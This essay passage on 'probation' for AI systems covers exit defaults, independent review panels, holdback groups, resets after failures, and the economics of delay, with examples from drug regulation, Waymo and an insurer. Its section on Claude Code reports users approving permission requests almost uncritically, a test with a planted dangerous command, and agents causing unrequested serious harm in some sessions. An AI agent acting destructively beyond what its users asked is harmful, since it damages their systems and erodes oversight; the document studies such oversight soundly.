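People forget deadlines and put off awkward decisions, so an exit rule also needs a default outcome if nobody acts. For a long time, new US federal employees kept their jobs after probation unless a manager dismissed them. President Trump reversed this default in April 2025. Under his order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (Federal Register, 2025), the job ends on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies in the preceding 30 days that keeping the employee "advances the public interest".

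The order cites two earlier reviews. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies could use probation more effectively to remove unsuitable staff. In 2005 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, recommended that nobody complete probation merely because a manager did nothing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Probationary Periods to Improve the Federal Service* (2025) says that employees had been gaining tenure "by default".

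These findings support a new default, but the order changed more than the default. The Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on “Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service”* says that agencies could previously remove probationers only over their performance or conduct. Agencies can now also consider their own needs, and the employee has to show why staying would serve the public interest. An employee with a good record could therefore lose the job for reasons unrelated to that record. An employee could also lose the job because somebody forgot a form, although the agency then has 30 days to request reinstatement.

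Suppose a large company has 100 AI systems reaching the end of probation, and 20 of them are bad. Its managers review only 50 of the 100, chosen without regard to quality, but they judge those 50 correctly.

| Default | Bad systems promoted | Good systems withdrawn | Systems still on probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Continue the probation | 0 | 0 | 50 |

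Continuing looks best in the table, because a system on probation can do only limited harm and a good one remains in use. But it gives managers little reason to finish the reviews, and some of those 50 systems may stay on probation for years. Withdrawal gives anyone who relies on a good system a strong reason to demand a review. The company could combine the two by allowing one three-month extension and withdrawing any system that nobody has reviewed by then.

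New York City's schools show what extending teachers' probation can do. *Performance Screens for School Improvement* (Loeb, Miller and Wyckoff, 2014) examines a tenure reform that began there in the 2009–10 school year. Before the reform, 94 per cent of the teachers who came up for tenure received it, often on little evidence. The city then gave principals more information about each teacher, including how much pupils' test scores had improved, and required them to explain any recommendation that went against strong evidence.

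From 2010–11 to 2012–13, an average of 56 per cent of teacher candidates received tenure. Refusals rose only from 2 to 3 per cent, while extensions rose from fewer than 4 per cent of candidates to 41 per cent.

Many of these teachers then left voluntarily. The next year, 75 per cent of those with extensions returned to their school, compared with 90 per cent of those with tenure. Among teachers in the same school with the same rating from the principal, those with extensions were nine percentage points more likely to move to another school and four points more likely to leave the city's schools. That comes to about five extra departures per 100 candidates, while refusals rose by only one. The researchers could not rule out that other differences between the two groups contributed to the gap.

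Schools probably gained from the departures. Loeb and colleagues had no data on the actual replacements, so they compared the departing teachers with likely replacements, teachers the same schools had hired a year or more earlier. The share rated effective or highly effective was 45 percentage points higher among the likely replacements. Part of that gap is automatic, because principals gave extensions mainly to teachers they had rated below effective. Test scores are better evidence. In English, the likely replacements did better by a fifth of a standard deviation, a little more than the gain from hiring a teacher with six years' experience instead of a beginner. In maths, the difference could have been due to chance.

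The insurer can't expect an extension to have the same effect on an AI system, because the system won't get discouraged and look for another job. Extending the system's probation helps only if the insurer collects evidence it lacked or the supplier repairs a fault, so the insurer should write down which of these it is waiting for.

### Who decides

The person who decides whether to end or restart the separation should not be the one who gains most from a particular answer. If the head of claims has promised the board savings from the AI, she will find it hard to judge a borderline record fairly. The supplier has an even stronger interest in the outcome.

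In large drug trials, a data monitoring committee usually reviews the results while the trial is running. Its members are typically doctors and a statistician with no financial stake in the drug. The company paying for the trial normally does not know how the drug is doing compared with the placebo. The committee advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. In December 2006 the committee for the torcetrapib trial reported that more patients were dying on the drug than on the placebo, and Pfizer ended the trial.

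Keeping the interim results from the company also protects the trial. Managers who saw an encouraging trend might change the main measure to suit it, and doctors who saw a bad one might stop recruiting patients.

AI developers more often judge their own record. OpenAI decided both to suspend its long-running model and to restore access to it, and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its AI's renewals in Utah. A developer knows where its system is likely to fail and can act within hours, but neither advantage requires giving it the final say. The insurer could let the supplier explain each error to a small panel, perhaps an actuary, a complaints manager and an adjuster from another department, and ask it to leave before the vote.

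The panel would need the power to order its own checks. If it saw only the supplier's summary, it would have little room for independent judgment, because the supplier would already have chosen the cases and decided what counts as an error. Panel members may also be too cautious if people will blame them for a bad promotion but never for a delay.

New York's reform was a compromise. Principals could still recommend tenure for a teacher with weak results, but they had to give the superintendent a reason, and the superintendent made the decision. The insurer could do the same with its head of claims. A written reason gives others something specific to challenge, although it does not prevent a bad decision.

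### Why counting should outlast restrictions

Drugs provide the clearest evidence that a good record can miss serious problems. The FDA approved 222 new drugs and biological treatments from 2001 to 2010, and about 32 per cent of them had at least one safety event after approval by February 2017. Fricker, writing for the cancer news service ecancer, reports 123 events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The Hospitalist explains that uncommon or slow harms may become evident only when more people take a drug for longer.

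The FDA withdrew only three of the drugs, and in the other cases doctors mostly needed a warning, so these numbers don't mean that it should have kept a third of them off the market. The FDA could lift the main restriction at approval because somebody was still collecting reports of harm.

Drugs that reach the market on less evidence need watching at least as closely. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, on condition that companies later confirmed the benefit. It found that 69 per cent of them had a safety action after approval, at a median of 2.2 years.

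That is about twice 32 per cent, but the study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label. Boxed warnings, safety announcements and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 per cent. The drugs had also been on the market for different lengths of time, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show whether early approval is riskier. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research that found that drugs approved through accelerated routes were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later.

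New findings did not end with full approval either. Of the 33 cancer drugs that later received full approval, 26 had a safety action at some point, compared with six of the 11 that companies withdrew. The difference could be due to chance.

Europe's black triangle shows that a label may achieve little without a separate count. The triangle appears in a medicine's leaflet with a sentence asking people to report side effects, but it does not restrict the medicine. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019), regulators compared side-effect reports for 11 medicines in the year before and the year after each joined the list of medicines that carry it. Reports began to rise faster for two of the five medicines with new active substances. Of the six listed because regulators had ordered a safety study, three showed no change and three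 showed a decline. The Commission could not conclude that the triangle had any effect, although 11 medicines are too few to rule one out.

Many readers did not understand the triangle. In a survey of 2,918 people, 51 per cent had seen it, and only 36 per cent could explain it acceptably. One national regulator thought some patients were avoiding marked medicines. The list also grew from 105 medicines in April 2013 to 2,099 in December 2016, mostly because regulators had added long-established drugs that needed further study. A company that labelled every document AI had touched might have the same problem, since people would soon stop noticing the label.

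About 60 per cent of EU countries did not specifically identify side-effect reports for medicines on the list. Those countries had the label but did not count the reports separately, and a separate count would have been more useful than the label for discovering a fault.

Five years may also be too short. The study of rodent research cites an earlier finding that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA (2024), says a medicine typically has a black triangle for five years but may keep it longer while the company completes studies or other obligations.

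Continued monitoring sometimes finds very little. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* looked at 24 studies that Korea required after approval. The 22 that measured effectiveness found nothing clearly inconsistent with the earlier trials. But none had a comparison group, so a modest change would have been hard to detect. This is a reason to keep the parts of a record that take little effort, such as automatic counts and a small random sample, and to order special studies only to answer a particular question.

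Software companies solve the problem of comparison by keeping a long-term control group, often called a holdback. After releasing a new feature, they leave a small random share of users on the old version for weeks or months. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) describes this method and a variant in which a company releases a feature to everyone and later moves a random tenth of users back to the old version. Such groups can reveal effects that build up slowly. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that Google users who saw more or poorer advertisements gradually became less likely to click on any.

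The insurer could leave a random 5 per cent of claims with its clerks after the AI takes over the rest. Keeping this control group costs some money, but it makes the next failure easier to recognise. It also makes the failure easier to reverse, because the clerks stay in practice and can take the work back.

### When users end the probation themselves

Restrictions can also disappear without anyone deciding to lift them. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Users were in effect applying their own exit rules, usually without stating them or measuring anything.

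Some of these users may have had good reasons, since they had seen a lot of the agent's work and interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, provided they can step in when it matters. Stepping in works for a long job that is slowly going wrong, but nobody can interrupt a single command that deletes a database. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so part of the increase may reflect who was left.

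Users can leave approval switched on and still approve requests without really checking them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks turned off. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presented, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than individual commands.

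Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 people for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Real users may be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but real users also see far more requests.

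A physician who approved everything from Legion Health's AI without reading it would record 100 per cent agreement and could meet an exit rule based on it. The insurer could have the same problem if its adjuster began to approve each draft in ten seconds, so it has to keep measuring her catch rate.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the informal exit with a formal one by making an automated check the default for most individual users and small teams. The check lets routine actions through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

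Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of flagged real sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Still, it measured how much protection the old restriction gave before removing it, which few operators seem to do.

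### A new version

After a change to the system, a new use or a failure, the operator has to decide how much of the probation to repeat.

The FDA lets makers of medical AI settle some of this in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product. The maker can then release a change without a new application if the change falls within the plan and passes the tests. Any other significant change needs a new review.

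This gives a company a reason to think about resets before it has a finished update that it is eager to release. The method suits predictable changes, such as retraining a model on scans from a new machine. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because a supplier may replace the whole model and nobody can list in advance everything that will be different. The insurer could still agree on its response beforehand:

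| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier corrects the spelling in a standard letter | Record the change and carry on |
| The AI gets a new rule on flood damage | Review every flood claim until it has used the rule 50 times |
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | Run the new one in shadow mode, then return to 400 claims a month |
| The insurer wants the AI to decide commercial claims | Start a separate probation for those claims |

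The AI could keep its status on ordinary claims while it went through the second or fourth of these. An operator can limit a reset in this way only if it records which version and which rule produced each decision.

### A new use

Under the US rules for federal employees, earlier service counts towards a new probation only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work, with no more than one break, of at most 30 days. First-time managers serve another probation, even after decades in government. An excellent engineer can be a poor manager of engineers, and an AI that decides claims well may similarly be poor at supervising other AI systems that decide them.

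Driverless taxi companies also need new permission when they expand to new areas or change vehicles. In January 2026 Waymo asked to extend its service to more of California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. It already had a long record, but not with that vehicle in those areas. The DMV approved the new areas and the vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) then approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August.

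### A failure

Making a repaired system pass the whole test again from the beginning is not always cautious enough, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*. Restarting the test ignores the earlier successes, which seems cautious, but it also ignores the failure.

Suppose the insurer requires 300 claims without a grave mistake, enough to suggest that the AI makes one in fewer than 1 per cent of claims. The AI makes a grave mistake on its 50th claim, and the supplier repairs the fault. Starting the count again would require 300 more clean claims. But if the repair did nothing, the earlier mistake would still count, and the AI would need about 470 claims in total, or 420 more. If the mistake had come on the 250th claim, the same calculation would require only 220 more. The insurer can allow for both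 possibilities by requiring the larger number, which is 420 after the early mistake and 300 after the late one.

Waymo's freeway incidents show why a repair deserves this suspicion. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

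On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV as saying that the cars had entered construction zones again after earlier restrictions and repairs. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the one on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries. But a failure that recurs after a repair is evidence against the repair as well as the original system, and the DMV was right not to wait until a car hit a worker.

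The reset applied only to the part of the service that had failed. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, where Waymo has most of its evidence that they crash less often than human drivers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance". That was sensible, since the same software was driving the cars in Phoenix and Miami.

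The conditions for the cars' return are less clear. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has given no timetable. It has not publicly defined "reliably" either. Counting freeway miles would be a poor test, because a car can drive thousands of them without encountering a closed lane. The DMV could instead require the cars to handle a certain number of construction zones with several layouts, including those they got wrong in May and November.

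A company can also tighten its rules for everyone who uses AI, without withdrawing a particular system. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had responded to a series of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes to its code. Amazon disputed the link with AI, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. If so, a rule for AI-assisted changes would miss most of the causes. To settle the question, Amazon would have to compare how often AI-assisted changes and other changes fail when engineers of similar seniority make them.

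## What probation costs and when delay is worth it

Amazon's approval rule took up senior engineers' time whether or not AI had caused the outages. Every probationary restriction has a drawback of this kind, which the operator has to weigh against the harm the restriction prevents.

### Four costs

The biggest drawback of probation is usually that people go without the new system's benefits. While the insurer's AI decides 400 claims a month, the other 19,600 customers wait for a clerk, even if the AI turns out to be faster and just as accurate.

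Checking takes time too. The senior adjusters re-examine 800 claims a month, half of them decided by clerks. At half an hour per claim, this takes 400 hours a month, or the work of two or three full-time adjusters.

If the supplier replaces the model before the probation ends, some of that work is wasted. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait for something better. A firm that deploys now benefits from only part of any later improvement, because its systems are built around the old model. Fast progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The insurer could still use its procedure for checking claims with a new model, but the old model's error rate would be a poor guide to the new one's. Tewari counts only the firm's own gains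 and leaves out harm to customers.

Finally, a rival insurer that skips probation may pay claims faster and win customers. The insurer that keeps probation loses business, but society loses much less, because the customers who leave get the faster service, along with its risks. Requiring probation of every insurer would remove this disadvantage.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI would save £5 of staff time on each claim. The insurer handles about 4,600 claims a week, so each week of waiting costs it about £23,000, and a three-month probation costs about £300,000. (This ignores the few claims the AI decides during the trial.)

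There is a 10 per cent chance that the AI wrongly refuses 9 per cent of claims, compared with the clerks' 3 per cent. If it does and the insurer releases it to everyone, it would wrongly refuse about 276 more customers a week than the clerks would. The expected harm depends on whether the insurer can take the work back from the AI and whether customers can recover their money.

| After a full release | Customers get their money late and lose £100 each | Customers never get their money and lose £1,500 each |
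|---|---|---|
| The clerks take the work back after four weeks | £11,000 | £165,000 |
| The clerks have gone, so the AI stays for a year | £144,000 | £2,160,000 |

Waiting is worth paying £300,000 for only in the bottom right-hand cell, where the insurer can reverse neither the release nor the harm. If the chance of a bad AI were 20 per cent, the expected harm would double, and waiting would also be worthwhile in the cell above.

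If the insurer pays only £100 of each customer's £1,500 loss, however, its own expected cost in the worst case is £144,000, and customers bear the other £2 million. The insurer may then prefer to release the AI at once, because doing so saves it money.

The first month of probation is also far more useful than the next two. An AI with a 9 per cent error rate would fail the insurer's test more than 99 times in 100 after 400 claims, provided the adjusters report promptly. The later months mainly help catch smaller faults. An AI with a 5 per cent error rate would pass about a quarter of the time after one month and about a tenth after three.

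If there were a 10 per cent chance of this smaller fault, the two extra months would cost £200,000 but avoid only about £108,000 of expected harm, even in the worst case. The insurer would need another reason to continue, such as having seen too few claims of some important type.

### What the economic models assume

Economists have asked a similar question about whole societies, and their answers depend heavily on how they think people discover harm.

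In the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that may one day cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when:

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster has about a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and half the sectors using it will be stuck. Multiplying these gives a sector a 0.5 per cent chance each year of being stuck when the disaster arrives, so it should wait if the loss from being stuck is more than 200 times the yearly gain.

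Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. After 20 such years, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to about 8. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In the example, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster growth leads to slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters less when more of the benefit lies in the future.

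These long delays depend on strong assumptions. One is that the two technologies start out equally good, so a sector loses nothing at first by waiting. Another is that the damage is one to five times the sector's output and continues indefinitely if the sector is stuck. The insurer's AI, by contrast, would save money from the first day, and most of its mistakes on small claims can be corrected.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors use the technology. Their reason is that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

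Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible use that has begun, so slower adoption slows learning. He compares this with "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without adopting the AI.

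In an invented example, an AI at full use brings £1 million of benefits a year, but it has a 25 per cent chance of also doing £4 million of damage a year, so its average net gain is zero. In the second year, the operator expands the AI to full use if no harm has appeared, and otherwise withdraws it if possible. The table gives the average gain over two years.

| First year | The operator can withdraw the AI | The operator cannot reduce its use |
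|---|---|---|
| Full use | £750,000 | £0 |
| Half use | £375,000 | £187,500 |
| No use and no tests | £0 | £0 |
| No use, but laboratory tests that have an even chance of finding any harm | £375,000 | £375,000 |

If the operator can withdraw the AI, the operator should start with full use, because it will know by the second year whether to continue. If the operator can't withdraw the AI, full use is no better than none. Half use is then better than either, but waiting for the laboratory's results is better still.

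Gans's assumption makes small trials look less informative than they often are. The insurer's 400 claims are 2 per cent of its monthly total, so in his model they would have a 2 per cent chance of revealing harm. But 400 claims would almost certainly reveal a 9 per cent error rate. His assumption fits harms that depend on scale, such as frauds that criminals attempt only once the AI decides most claims. However, more use doesn't speed up the discovery of a slow harm, such as a wrong refusal that only a court exposes.

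*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies compulsory trials. A developer can release an AI to a small group and then decide whether to release it to everyone. In the paper's main model, even a tiny trial reveals as much as a large one, so a trial is always worth running when a full release looks too risky.

A developer will not always run a probationary trial, because it weighs its revenue against only the harm it would suffer itself, whereas a regulator would count the harm to everyone. Both would release a system at once if there were little uncertainty about its effects, and test it if there were a lot. When uncertainty is moderate, the developer skips a trial that society needs.

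Making developers pay for damage afterwards would solve this if they could always pay in full, but in practice their liability is limited. The regulator could instead charge them in advance for the expected damage. But if developers disagreed about the risk, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to each developer's expectations, which would give developers a reason to misstate them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour compulsory trials followed by approval, as with drugs.

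In the model, trials can also lead a regulator to choose more innovative systems. In one example, a regulator that had to release a system to everyone at once would choose an innovation level of 0.16 on the model's scale. If a trial would fully reveal the harm, the regulator would choose 10.7, because it could withdraw a system that turned out badly.

The 2024 revision of the 2023 paper warned that developers might still build riskier systems than society would want. A new version, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), concludes that a two-stage policy achieves the best outcome for society. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial, then uses what it has learned to decide between general release and withdrawal.

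*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that nobody can scale it back. It recommends an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far firms may spread the technology by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how much risk it is willing to take. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the limit later. The insurer's limits of 400 and then 2,000 claims a month work in a similar way, although the proof does not determine those numbers. An insurer that can take work back from its AI also has less reason to go slowly than one that can't.

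Deploying AI slowly can help even if nobody learns anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that it gives people time to develop safeguards, and *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) treats staged deployment as a way to slow the displacement of workers.

### The argument that delay kills

The debate over drug approval offers evidence that caution can be deadly. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA has an incentive to be too slow, because newspapers can find the victims of a dangerous drug it approves, but nobody blames it for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die because it held back a good one.

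A change in American law made it possible to estimate the losses from delay. From 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall to these laws.

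Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimate that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000. They deliberately set the second figure high by attributing every later safety withdrawal to the laws that sped up access and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Philipson and Sun value the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

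This is strong evidence against leaving finished applications in a queue but much weaker evidence against collecting data, because the laws sped up the FDA's reviews but companies still had to complete their trials. For the insurer, the equivalent reform would be hiring more adjusters so that results come back within days.

The estimates of harm also leave out drugs that hurt people but stayed on the market. Free the People's *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans*, which argues for faster approval, acknowledges research by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard that links faster approval to more safety changes later on drug labels. Kesselheim considered the extra risk reasonable for a very promising drug that meets a need in a serious illness.

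Defenders of caution usually cite thalidomide, which went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which argues for faster approval, companies sold it in more than 40 countries before its link to severe birth defects became clear. Wider use revealed the harm too late to protect thousands of children, who could not have agreed to the risk.

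The same approval standard can be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with that of rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They found that the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was too lax.

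An AI operator should accept weaker evidence where people have no good alternative. A medical AI may warrant a shorter probation in a district without doctors than in a city hospital, provided somebody can still deal with its mistakes.

Operators can also shorten a trial by counting earlier evidence. The FDA is becoming more open to Bayesian methods, which let researchers include results from previous studies when they analyze a new trial. But Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the statistician Sander Greenland warns researchers could use this freedom to massage their data. The insurer could give some weight to the AI's record at another company, but it should decide how much before its own trial begins.

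In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the argument against delay on the largest scale. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people could expect to live another 1,400 years with it and 40 without it, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

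Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The comparison with surgery also has a weakness, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of a disaster that killed everyone.

Even so, Bostrom finds that under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In his model, the best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. By the same reasoning, an operator whose probation has stopped producing useful evidence should either change the test or make a decision.

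### People who did not choose the trial

Guerreiro and colleagues point out that people can avoid the harm an AI does to its users by not using it, but cannot avoid the harm it does to bystanders. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a cyclist on the same street hasn't consented to the risk. Even users may be unable to protect themselves if they don't understand the risk.

The strongest case for caution is that early harm to bystanders is easy to miss. An operator knows who its customers are and can ask them what went wrong, but it may never hear from a bystander. Customers who never appeal a wrong refusal are nearly as hard to count. Leaving these people out of the calculation makes delay look less worthwhile than it is.

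The people who bear the risk of a trial may gain little from it. The insurer's first 1,200 claimants face an untested system, while most of the benefit goes to later customers and shareholders. Choosing claims at random at least prevents the insurer from testing the AI on the people least likely to complain.

The insurer could tell customers about the trial and let them ask for a clerk instead. This would make the sample less representative, but the insurer could record how many people opted out and whether their claims were unusual. Bystanders can rarely opt out, so an operator that endangers them needs a regulator's permission or some other public decision. Their safety is also a reason to start where mistakes do the least damage.

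Delay also affects people who did not choose it, such as a patient who dies waiting for a drug. That is a reason to make trials quick and useful, and to offer early access to the people with the most to gain, but not to expose everyone without asking them.

A careful trial can leave its participants better protected than other customers. If a bad AI wrongly refuses 36 of the 400 claims in a month, the senior adjusters can find and correct those refusals. Clerks would wrongly refuse only about 12 of another 400 claims, but if 40 per cent of those customers never appealed, about five would never get their money. As long as the adjusters were prompt and accurate, the trial's customers would face more delays but fewer permanent losses.

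The insurer could also pay each of the 36 customers £500 for the trouble. This would cost £18,000 a month, less than the insurer expects to save in one week if the AI eventually takes over all the claims.
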